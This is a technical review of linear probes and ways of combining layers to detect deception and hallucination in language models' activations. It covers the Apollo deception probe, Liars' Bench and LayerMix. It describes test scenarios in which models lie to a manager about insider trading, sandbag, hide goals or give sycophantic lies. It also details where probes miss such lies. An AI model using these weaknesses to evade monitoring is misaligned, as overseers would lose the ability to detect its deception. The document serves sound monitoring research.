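# Combining evidence from several layers to monitor language models from the inside

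## Probes, layers and the ways to combine them

Activation monitoring means watching a language model through the numbers it computes as it processes text, in addition to the text it writes. Its main tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes some of those numbers as input and returns a score for a property such as deception or harmful intent. Large models compute in dozens of successive layers, and most probes use numbers from just one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, probed three models for made-up answers and found a different best layer in each. One layer may also not hold everything a monitor needs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite work suggesting that language models may represent some things across several layers at once. Researchers have therefore tried many ways of combining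 layers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, called an embedding. A series of layers then updates all the vectors. In each layer, an attention block copies information between the vectors of different tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

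For probing, the important fact is that layers add to the vectors and do not replace them. Write h(l) for the vector of one token as it enters layer l, a(l) for the output of the attention part and m(l) for the output of the feed-forward part. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update as

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

so the contribution of a layer is simply the difference h(l+1) − h(l). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and likened it to a communication channel, from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the sum out in full: the final vector equals the embedding plus the contributions of all the layers. An activation, in what follows, is the value of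 the stream for one token at one layer. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters it is a list of roughly 4,000 numbers.

If a layer adds a vector that is short compared with the stream, h(l+1) points in nearly the same direction as h(l). Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) found values above 0.95 between successive layers in the later middle part of two models of that size. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found even higher similarity in larger models. They first subtracted each layer's average vector so that an offset common to all tokens could not produce the effect.

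If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its predecessor, its component perpendicular to that predecessor is still about 31% as long as the vector itself. The signal a probe needs can be small. In the activations that Lee and colleagues studied, the direction that best separated made-up answers from others accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Layers can also remove information. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless another layer deletes it, and Csordás and colleagues found signs of deletion on a large scale. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, many layers in the first half add vectors that point partly against the stream, while from around the middle onward, layers mostly strengthen what is already there. So a signal that is easy to detect at one layer could well be faint twenty layers later.

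### What a probe is

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the linear probe as the best-studied kind and define it as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. In symbols,

p = σ(w·h(l) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w·h(l) is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside σ is the logit. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, stores the activations at layer l, and fits w and b so that p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The model's own weights do not change. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which adds capacity but also adds parameters to fit.

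The idea comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to every layer of several image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They took care not to let the measurement influence the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last probed layer.

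Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of a language model mainly refines its prediction of the next token. A fact about the whole conversation may not matter much for that prediction, so the last layer is not the obvious choice for a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer from the middle of Google's model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of 80, chosen after comparing candidates.

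A successful probe shows only that some direction in the activations correlates with the label. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the open problems, since the variable a probe detects may or may not be one that drives the model's behaviour. If every deceptive example in the training data is about money, a "deception" probe may detect the topic of money rather than deception.

### Why monitor from inside

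One reason to use probes is that they need little compute. The obvious alternative is a black-box monitor, a second language model that judges the text of the first. Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the cost of running the system if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. A monitor with 8 billion parameters performs on the order of 8 billion multiplications for each token, while a linear probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers performs 4,000. That ratio of two million agrees with the saving of six orders of magnitude reported by McKenzie and colleagues. A probe can therefore check every conversation and pass the doubtful ones to a monitor that uses more compute.

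The other reason is that the text may not contain the evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some trait, here a hidden goal. Both deny having one particular goal, but only one is telling the truth. Once the researchers remove the written reasoning, the two transcripts have the same structure, and a monitor that sees only the text has no basis for telling them apart. The activations differ, but they would differ between any two models, so the comparison is informative only if the probe learned to detect lies from other data, as theirs did. Written reasoning would often help such a monitor, but Hollinsworth and colleagues call it fragile, since training can accidentally put pressure on it and models are getting more capable without it.

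### How to score a detector

A probe returns a number, which raises an alarm if it is above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice by averaging over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averaging also hides things. Suppose two detectors rank the same 110 conversations, 10 harmful and 100 harmless:

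| Detector | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 harmful, 5 harmless, 8 harmful, 95 harmless | 0.96 | 20% |
| B | 9 harmful, 40 harmless, 1 harmful, 60 harmless | 0.96 | 90% |

Ten harmful and 100 harmless conversations form 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. Detector A orders 2 × 100 + 8 × 95 = 960 of these pairs correctly, and detector B orders 9 × 100 + 1 × 60 = 960. A false-positive rate of 1% allows one false alarm, so the threshold must be above the second-highest score among the harmless conversations. Detector A scores five harmless conversations higher than eight of the harmful ones, so only two harmful conversations exceed its threshold.

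McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their chosen design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language-model monitor detected 55%. They concluded that neither was sufficient on its own where a false alarm directly affects a user.

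Even a 1% false-positive rate may be far too high. Among a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, detector B would catch 90 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Small test sets also give unreliable estimates of rates this low, because with 100 harmless examples, a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm.

All these figures describe performance on the data used to measure them. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it meets in use. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is a serious problem for a public service, and that training on long prompts instead raised the cost more than tenfold. A shift can scramble the ranking of the scores, which lowers AUROC, or it can push all the scores up or down together. In the second case AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold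 gives a quite different false-positive rate.

### Seven designs on a model with three layers

In a model with three layers, let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be one token's activations after layers 1, 2 and 3, each a vector of d numbers. Let z₁ = w₁·h₁ + b₁ be the logit of a linear probe trained on the first layer alone, and define z₂ and z₃ likewise for the second and third. Every design turns the three activations into one score s.

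The simplest uses a single layer, say the second:

s = σ(z₂)

Researchers often choose the layer by cross-validation. They train a probe on each layer using part of the labelled data, test it on the rest, repeat with other splits, and keep the layer with the best average score.

A cross-layer ensemble averages the scores of separate probes:

s = (σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) + σ(z₃)) / 3

Only the probes need training. In a deep model, one can leave out the weak layers. Lee and colleagues average the five layers that do best in cross-validation, and these tend to form a layer band, a run of neighbouring layers that all carry the signal.

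Stacking trains a second classifier on the outputs of the first ones:

s = σ(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + c)

A second classifier that takes the per-layer probes' outputs as input can give a reliable layer more weight than a noisy one. It should learn from examples that the probes did not train on, because a probe's outputs on its own training data overstate its accuracy. This scheme dates from 1992, and *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) applies it to detectors built on several different models.

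A concatenated probe joins the activations end to end into one vector of 3d numbers:

s = σ(w·(h₁; h₂; h₃) + b)

All 3d weights are trained together, so the weights for one layer can depend on what the other layers contribute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in a classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

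With attention over layers, the mixture changes from one input to the next:

s = σ(v·(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃) + b), where α₁ = e^(q·h₁) / (e^(q·h₁) + e^(q·h₂) + e^(q·h₃)), and likewise α₂ and α₃

The probe learns the vector q, which sets how much weight each layer gets on a given input. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer version that runs a small transformer over the sequence of layer activations. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), the layer weights α are learned constants, the same for every input.

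A subspace probe looks for what the layers have in common. It uses three matrices P₁, P₂ and P₃, each of which reduces d numbers to a much smaller number k, chosen so that P₁h₁, P₂h₂ and P₃h₃ agree as closely as possible over many texts:

s = σ(v·(P₁h₁ + P₂h₂ + P₃h₃)/3 + b)

Canonical correlation analysis is one way to find such matrices, and this step needs no labels.

The last design passes each activation through the model's own output stage, as if the network ended there:

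p₁ = softmax(U·norm(h₁)), and likewise p₂ and p₃

s = σ(v·(f(p₁); f(p₂); f(p₃)) + b)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, U is the matrix that turns a vector into one score per vocabulary token, softmax converts those scores into probabilities, and f picks out a few numbers of interest, such as the probability of the word "yes". *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) gives this form of the readout step, commonly called the logit lens. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer because, as Lawson and colleagues explain, the stream does not encode things in exactly the same way at every depth.

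Stacking and mixing the activations with constant α are both restricted forms of concatenation, so a concatenated probe can express whatever they can. The stacked score above, v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃, is, up to a constant, a weighted sum over all three activations in which each layer's weights must be a multiple of those its own probe had already learned. With mixing, the weights on the three layers must all be multiples of a single vector v. This is sensible only if each dimension keeps roughly the same meaning from layer to layer, which *Shared Doubt* explicitly assumes. Concatenation has more parameters to fit: with d = 4,000, it must learn 12,000 weights at once, often from a few thousand labelled examples, whereas stacking adds four parameters to existing probes.

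The residual stream also explains what earlier layers could offer when h₃ already contains their sum. Write Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the contributions of the second and third layers, so that h₂ = h₁ + Δ₂ and h₃ = h₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the parts of w that fall on each layer. Then

u₁·h₁ + u₂·h₂ + u₃·h₃ = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·h₁ + (u₂ + u₃)·Δ₂ + u₃·Δ₃

A probe on h₃ alone applies the same weights to all three terms. The concatenated probe can weight each term separately, and it can recover information the first layer added even if the third layer removed it.

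### Layers and tokens are separate axes

The formulas above apply to a single token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model produces a grid of 80,000 activations, and a detector that gives one result for the whole conversation has to combine them across both layers and tokens.

Much of the work on probes studies how to combine evidence across tokens, and it doesn't show whether combining layers helps. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for combining tokens, all at layer 31: the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token only, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest average within a sliding window. Kramár and colleagues also fixed one layer and varied how they treated tokens, with long prompts in mind. If a very long document contains one harmful sentence, a mean over all tokens dilutes it, while with a maximum, any harmless token could set off a false alarm.

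The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse combining layers with combining tokens. An "attention probe" in McKenzie and colleagues, or in Kramár and colleagues, attends over tokens at one layer, whereas the probe in Suresh and colleagues attends over layers at the last token of the response. Cunningham and colleagues concatenate layers and, in a separate step, average the logits over a sliding window of tokens.

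Many studies change both which tokens a probe reads and how it combines layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare an ensemble of linear probes with what they call an axial probe. The ensemble reads the last token at several layers and averages the results. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers over the final two turns of the conversation. If the axial probe does better, the gain might come from the extra tokens, the way it combines layers, or its greater capacity. A comparison has to hold the tokens fixed to isolate the effect of the layers. Lee and colleagues did this by running Suresh and colleagues' code on the same stored last-token activations as their own averaging method.

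## One layer: the deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B

One of the most widely reused deception probes takes its input from just one of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They wanted to know whether a linear probe trained on simple examples of dishonesty would also detect lies in more realistic settings, such as when a model hides an illegal trade from its manager.

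### Training data, layer and pooling

They tried two training sets. The first, from earlier work by Zou and colleagues, pairs each factual statement with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. The response, for instance a sentence about the blue whale, is the same in both cases, and the probe is trained to identify the preceding instruction from the response's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use the same method but leave out the last five tokens of each response, so that the probe cannot learn from whether the sentence turns out true or false. They argue that the remaining difference is the intent to deceive, but it could also be a more superficial trace of the instruction.

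The other training set consists of a model's answers in short role-playing scenarios that give it an opportunity to lie. OpenAI's GPT-4o labels each answer as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. The set is small. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) uses a version with 371 answers, of which 172 are deceptive, 140 ambiguous and only 59 honest.

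The probe trained on instructions uses layer 22, a little over a quarter of the way through the model. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team selected the layer using probes from the logistic-regression family. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses role-play data to select a layer for the same probe and also arrives at 22.

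Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, rebuilt the probe and give the remaining details. They rescale the activations using the training data and fit a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty is needed because each activation has 8,192 numbers and the training set has only 306 pairs of responses, so many weight vectors would fit the data perfectly.

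In training, every token of a response counts as a separate example. In testing, the detector averages over the T tokens of the response. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the logits or the activations:

(1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = w·((1/T) Σₜ hₜ) + b

Like any mean over tokens, this one dilutes a single false sentence in a long answer.

### What the probe caught

Two of the tests concern insider trading. In the first, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and has to decide whether to admit this in a report. In the follow-up, it has already hidden the fact, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no such information. A third test concerns sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, and instructs the model to do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others. The role-playing scenarios also test the probe trained on instructions.

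Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of responses in ordinary chat, unrelated to deception, raised an alarm, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. In their reproduction, Casademunt and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing scenarios and a recall of 86.7%, which they describe as matching the original. Recall on that set therefore seems to be lower than the 95 to 99% range.

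The 1% false alarm rate applies to unrelated chat, which makes the result look better than it is. The probe scores ordinary chat far lower than text on deceptive themes, and its developers took this as a sign that it may partly detect text *about* deception. A trader who truthfully confesses to an insider trade also writes about deception, so a company that monitored such conversations with this threshold could get a false alarm rate well above 1%. The AUROCs are better evidence here because they compare honest and deceptive responses within the test sets.

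The probe also flagged some plainly honest responses, for reasons the developers could not always identify. When asked to judge the transcripts, GPT-4o did about as well as the probe. The developers concluded that probes are promising for monitoring but that this one was not good enough to be a robust defence. Later tests found larger gaps. For example, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the probe misses sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

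### Different lies, different depths

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks, 2025) is a good dataset for checking whether a different layer could have fixed such failures. It contains lies and honest answers that open-weight models produced in six scenarios. The scenarios differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about, which may be the world, the model itself or something in its context. For some of the lies, the transcript alone does not reveal that the model is lying.

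Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, took four of its subsets and compared two depths of Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. One layer was 20% of the way through the model, the depth that the original benchmark used, and the other 66%. The training data included 1,000 outright fabrications from DolusChat, another collection of lies. These are the AUROCs of their logistic-regression probe:

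| Subset | What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Its own properties, such as whether it is an AI, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question on biosecurity or cybersecurity, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
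| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer is better for the first two subsets and the earlier one for Harm-Pressure Choice. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies about a role or a secret require deeper processing, while lies under harm pressure come with surface cues, such as signs of refusal, that fade in later layers. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only two depths, without significance tests, and for Gender Secret the gain only takes the probe from below chance to slightly above it. The drop for Harm-Pressure Choice is more striking. The same training data give a weakly useful probe at the earlier layer and a misleading one at the deeper layer, so averaging the two would mix a weak signal with a reversed one.

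The effect of the kind of lie in the training data also depends on depth. For Convincing Game, training on exaggerations gave the best probe at 20% depth, while training on fabrications gave the best probe at 66%.

### What a score far below chance means

On the last subset, in which models deny hazardous knowledge, most probe types scored between 0.12 and 0.16. A score of 0.13 means that a random lie gets a higher deception score than a random honest answer only 13% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The activations therefore separate lies from honest answers along the probe's direction, but with the wrong sign, so honest answers usually get the higher deception scores. The same effect appears in the original benchmark, where one probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12.

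Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer and conclude that the model represents plain fabrications and false denials under safety pressure in opposite ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe partly responds to harmful or improper content. This would produce the same reversal because, in this subset, the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge and the lie resembles a polite refusal.

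Flipping the sign would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but it would also turn the 0.84 on Convincing Game into 0.16, so an operator would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. The activations do contain the information needed to detect the lies in this subset. When the researchers trained a new probe on half of the subset and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.94 at the earlier depth and 0.95 at the later one. That probe used activations from an added follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", so the comparison with the other probes is not exact. Still, the result suggests that the training data is the main problem, since the probes trained on other lies did poorly at both depths.

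A good ranking on these denials may not be enough either. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a probe at layer 36 that has an AUROC of 0.967 on them but flags none of the lies. The lies usually score higher than the honest answers, but they all fall below the threshold. The paper also reports that accuracy can drop sharply a few layers away from a good one. For another detection direction, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.910 at layer 40 but only 0.745 at layer 36 and 0.757 at layer 44. These figures come from a single run, so part of the difference may be noise.

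### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the choice of layer matters compared with other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the set of facts in the responses, the tokens used and the layer. They ran an analysis of variance, which splits the spread in the probes' AUROC into a share for each factor, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

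| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These results suggest that changing the instructions is the best use of limited time for improving a deception probe. With the layer fixed at 20, AUROC on one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie, was 0.374 with the standard instructions and 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. Over ten datasets, the mean rose from 0.689 to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best instructions for each dataset with hindsight. A single pair of instructions, chosen on separate validation examples, raised it to only 0.721.

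The layer's small share of the variance is consistent with the Liars' Bench results, because a factor's share depends on how widely it is varied. The researchers had written dozens of instruction pairs, but the Gemma probes covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all between the middle and three quarters of the way through. The layer's share would surely have been larger if they had included layer 2. The share also depends on the validation data, which came from three scenarios with fairly explicit lies. In one of these, Convincing Game, Moustafa's team also found only a moderate difference between depths. The validation data did not include the harm-pressure subsets, where depth reversed a probe's ranking. So the choice of layer may matter little for typical lies but a good deal for unusual ones.

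### Choosing a layer without the right labels

A reasonable default is to avoid the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, from every layer of several models and tested them on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They argue that intermediate layers have discarded low-level noise but kept most of the useful information.

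None of the 32 tasks involved deception, and many layers are "near the middle". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* lists ten lie probes for Llama 3.3 70B, at layers from 18 to 36. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of the same model after training probes on one type of true and false statement and testing them on others. In most of their models, transfer between factual truth and sycophancy peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once in the late layers.

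The usual method of choosing a layer is cross-validation on the training data, and it can go badly wrong. For two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, the standard validation procedure in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* selected layers 4 and 5. This is likely because the training examples are too easy, at least for the probe trained on instructions. A probe can separate the two classes once an early layer has copied a trace of the word "dishonest" to the later tokens. Moving that probe from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one test and lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another.

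Tests on familiar data may not show which layer will fail on new data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a different tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On familiar classification tasks, it did about equally well whether the activations came from 25%, 50% or 75% depth. On new tests, in which a model keeps a secret, it did clearly worse with activations from 75% depth than with those from 50%.

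One can make the selection itself a test of transfer. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) uses several labelled source datasets and none of the labels from the target. It fits a direction at each layer j on part of each source s, measures the AUROC on the rest, and keeps the layer with the best average over the S sources:

L = argmaxⱼ (1/S) Σₛ AUROC(s, j)

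This favours layers that work for many kinds of data, but it will not help much if the target differs from all the sources, as the denials of hazardous knowledge differ from ordinary fabrications.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, choose the layer without any labels. Their rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. To estimate it, they compare each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with the distance to its second nearest, r₂. If the data have dimension d, then

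P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

The second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest in a quarter of cases in two dimensions, and in about one case in a thousand in ten dimensions. The dimension estimated from these distances tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output. The rule picks the earliest peak that is not just a pause in a longer rise.

This rule did about as well at detecting made-up answers to questions as choosing the layer by the probe's loss on labelled validation data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the mean AUROC was 0.725 either way. The rule did better at detecting errors in summaries by a Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.771 against 0.712. But Wang and colleagues tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the probe still needs labels once the rule has chosen its layer. Given the same activations, the rule would also pick the same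 layer for deception as for any other property, although the Liars' Bench results suggest that the best layer can differ even between two kinds of lie.

The remaining option is to use labels from the target setting, but even these may not be enough to make a probe trained elsewhere work. Casademunt and colleagues tried every layer and ten pairs of instructions on Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model that often gives false answers on censored topics, and chose the combination that did best on their evaluation sets. That combination, at layer 47, had an AUROC of 0.791 on role-playing and 0.553 on the development questions about censored topics.

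Anyone with enough labelled lies from the target setting to choose a layer could also use them to train the probe. Natarajan and colleagues did this with 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest, getting an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The problem is harder for a kind of deception that nobody has labelled yet, because neither the best layer nor the right direction is known. Averaging several layers, as in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, avoids relying on a single layer, but choosing which layers to average also takes labelled examples.

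## Averaging probes from several layers: LayerMix and a 12-model deception study

Averaging protects against a bad choice of layer, and it can also reduce error. If probes on different layers make different errors, some of those errors cancel in the average. How much they cancel depends mostly on how strongly the probes' scores correlate.

### How much an average can gain

Take K probes, one per layer, and look at their scores on honest texts only. Each probe's scores vary from text to text with variance s², and any two probes' scores have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

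(1/K²)(K·s² + K(K − 1)·r·s²) = s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. The first, r·s², comes from errors that all the probes share. Here r is the correlation within one class, because across honest and deceptive texts together, any two good probes correlate simply by giving lies higher scores.

Now suppose that deceptive texts have the same variance and correlation, and that every probe scores them higher by d standard deviations on average. Averaging leaves the gap between the classes unchanged but narrows the spread, so the separation grows from d to

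D = d / √(r + (1 − r)/K)

If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, AUROC = Φ(D/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random texts, and the difference between two scores has twice the variance of one. With five layers and d = 1.5, the formula gives:

| | Variance, in units of s² | Separation | AUROC | AUROC with unlimited layers |
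|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 1 | 1.50 | 0.856 | |
| Five probes, r = 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Five probes, r = 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.26 | 0.945 | 0.974 |

Neighbouring layers are probably closer to the first case, since each layer adds a fairly short vector to a shared residual stream. Layers further apart should share fewer errors, but one of them is often much weaker than the other. The average of two layers beats the stronger one only if the weaker layer's separation is more than √(2(1 + r)) − 1 times the stronger layer's. This threshold is 0.95 for r = 0.9 and 0.61 for r = 0.3. Averaging highly correlated layers therefore gains little, and including a weak layer can easily make the result worse than using the best layer alone.

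### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues tested a cross-layer ensemble called LayerMix on made-up answers, or hallucinations. It has three stages:

1. Fit a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights to every layer, and measure each layer's mean AUROC by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest means.
3. Retrain a probe on each of these layers with all the training data, and average the five probabilities with equal weights.

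This takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples once the activations are available. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method picked layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5 7B.

The main experiments used that model, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and added two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
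|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average over all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |

LayerMix beats the middle-layer probe by 0.013, which means 15 to 20% fewer false positives at 90% recall. Moving from the middle layer to the best one accounts for 0.011 of that gain, and averaging adds the other 0.002. In the formula above, a gain of 0.002 corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.97 if all five layers are equally good. Four of them are a bit weaker than the best one, so the true correlation is probably somewhat lower.

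A more natural comparison for LayerMix would be a single layer chosen by the same cross-validation, which needs the same labels and almost the same computation. The study doesn't report this separately. Where it varies the number of layers, its one-layer result uses the layer chosen in hindsight. The ensemble scored between 0.952 and 0.953 with three, seven or ten layers, so the exact number hardly matters.

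On TruthfulQA, averaging every layer does worse than using the middle layer alone. A randomly chosen layer scores only 0.879 there, compared with 0.931 on FaithDial, so weak layers dilute the average more. Two other rules for picking five layers did no better than using them all. Ranking layers by the standardised distance between the class means picked scattered layers and scored 0.943, and a rule that favoured diversity scored 0.944. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a looser rule for the linear ensemble in their deception work, averaging every layer whose probe has a training loss below 0.6. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69 on balanced data, so this removes only layers where the probe learned very little.

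### More complicated ways to combine the layers

CLAP, a small transformer that attends over the layers, scored lower than LayerMix in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison is a little unfair to CLAP. Lee and colleagues trained it with three-fold cross-validation, so each round used two thirds of the data, compared with four fifths for LayerMix. They also note that they tested CLAP outside the setting it was designed for, which is monitoring a model while it generates an answer.

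They built several more alternatives themselves. A probe trained on the concatenated activations of three layers, from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, had an AUROC of 0.870. This is strange, because the middle layer alone scores 0.941, and the concatenated probe could copy the middle-layer probe by setting its other weights to zero. The problem must therefore be in the fitting. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since the probe had three times as many weights under the same penalty.

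A form of stacking did about as badly, with an AUROC of 0.862. It reduced each of 15 layers to one number and trained a second classifier on those numbers. It found each layer's direction differently from LayerMix, so the low score may have little to do with stacking. Using each layer's own contribution to the residual stream gave 0.810. Two designs based on the model's vocabulary scored 0.680 and 0.885.

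None of these alternatives beat one well-regularised logistic regression on the best layer. But the researchers built them to test particular hypotheses and don't present them as full-strength competitors. The results are therefore better evidence that a plain average is hard to beat on these datasets than that the other designs are generally bad.

### One mean shift in a lot of noise

Lee and colleagues attribute the success of simple probes to the shape of the data. Let μ₁ be the mean activation for made-up answers and μ₀ the mean for factual ones. The difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean-shift direction, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Projecting an activation onto δ alone gives an AUROC of 0.834, while a regularised probe that uses all the dimensions gets 0.952.

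A probe can beat this projection even if the classes differ only in their means. Noise along δ correlates with noise in other dimensions, so a probe can measure some of the noise there and subtract it. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹δ

With 4,000 dimensions, Σ has about 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. Shrinking the estimate towards a simpler matrix raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap to the regularised probe. This suggests that most of the apparent complexity came from the difficulty of estimating the noise.

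The study's other main argument, that the direction δ is necessary, is weaker. Its evidence is that removing δ from the activations lowered the AUROC to 0.499. But removing δ makes the two class means equal, and a logistic regression fitted to classes with equal means has its optimum at zero weights, so the same drop would happen on almost any dataset. The comparison with a neural network is more informative. A network with 256 hidden units could have found a useful curved boundary if there had been one, but it came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine conditions.

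There is also some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding δ to the layer 18 activations, or subtracting it, changed the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by up to 0.058, and ten random directions had smaller effects. This was a pilot with one model and one dataset.

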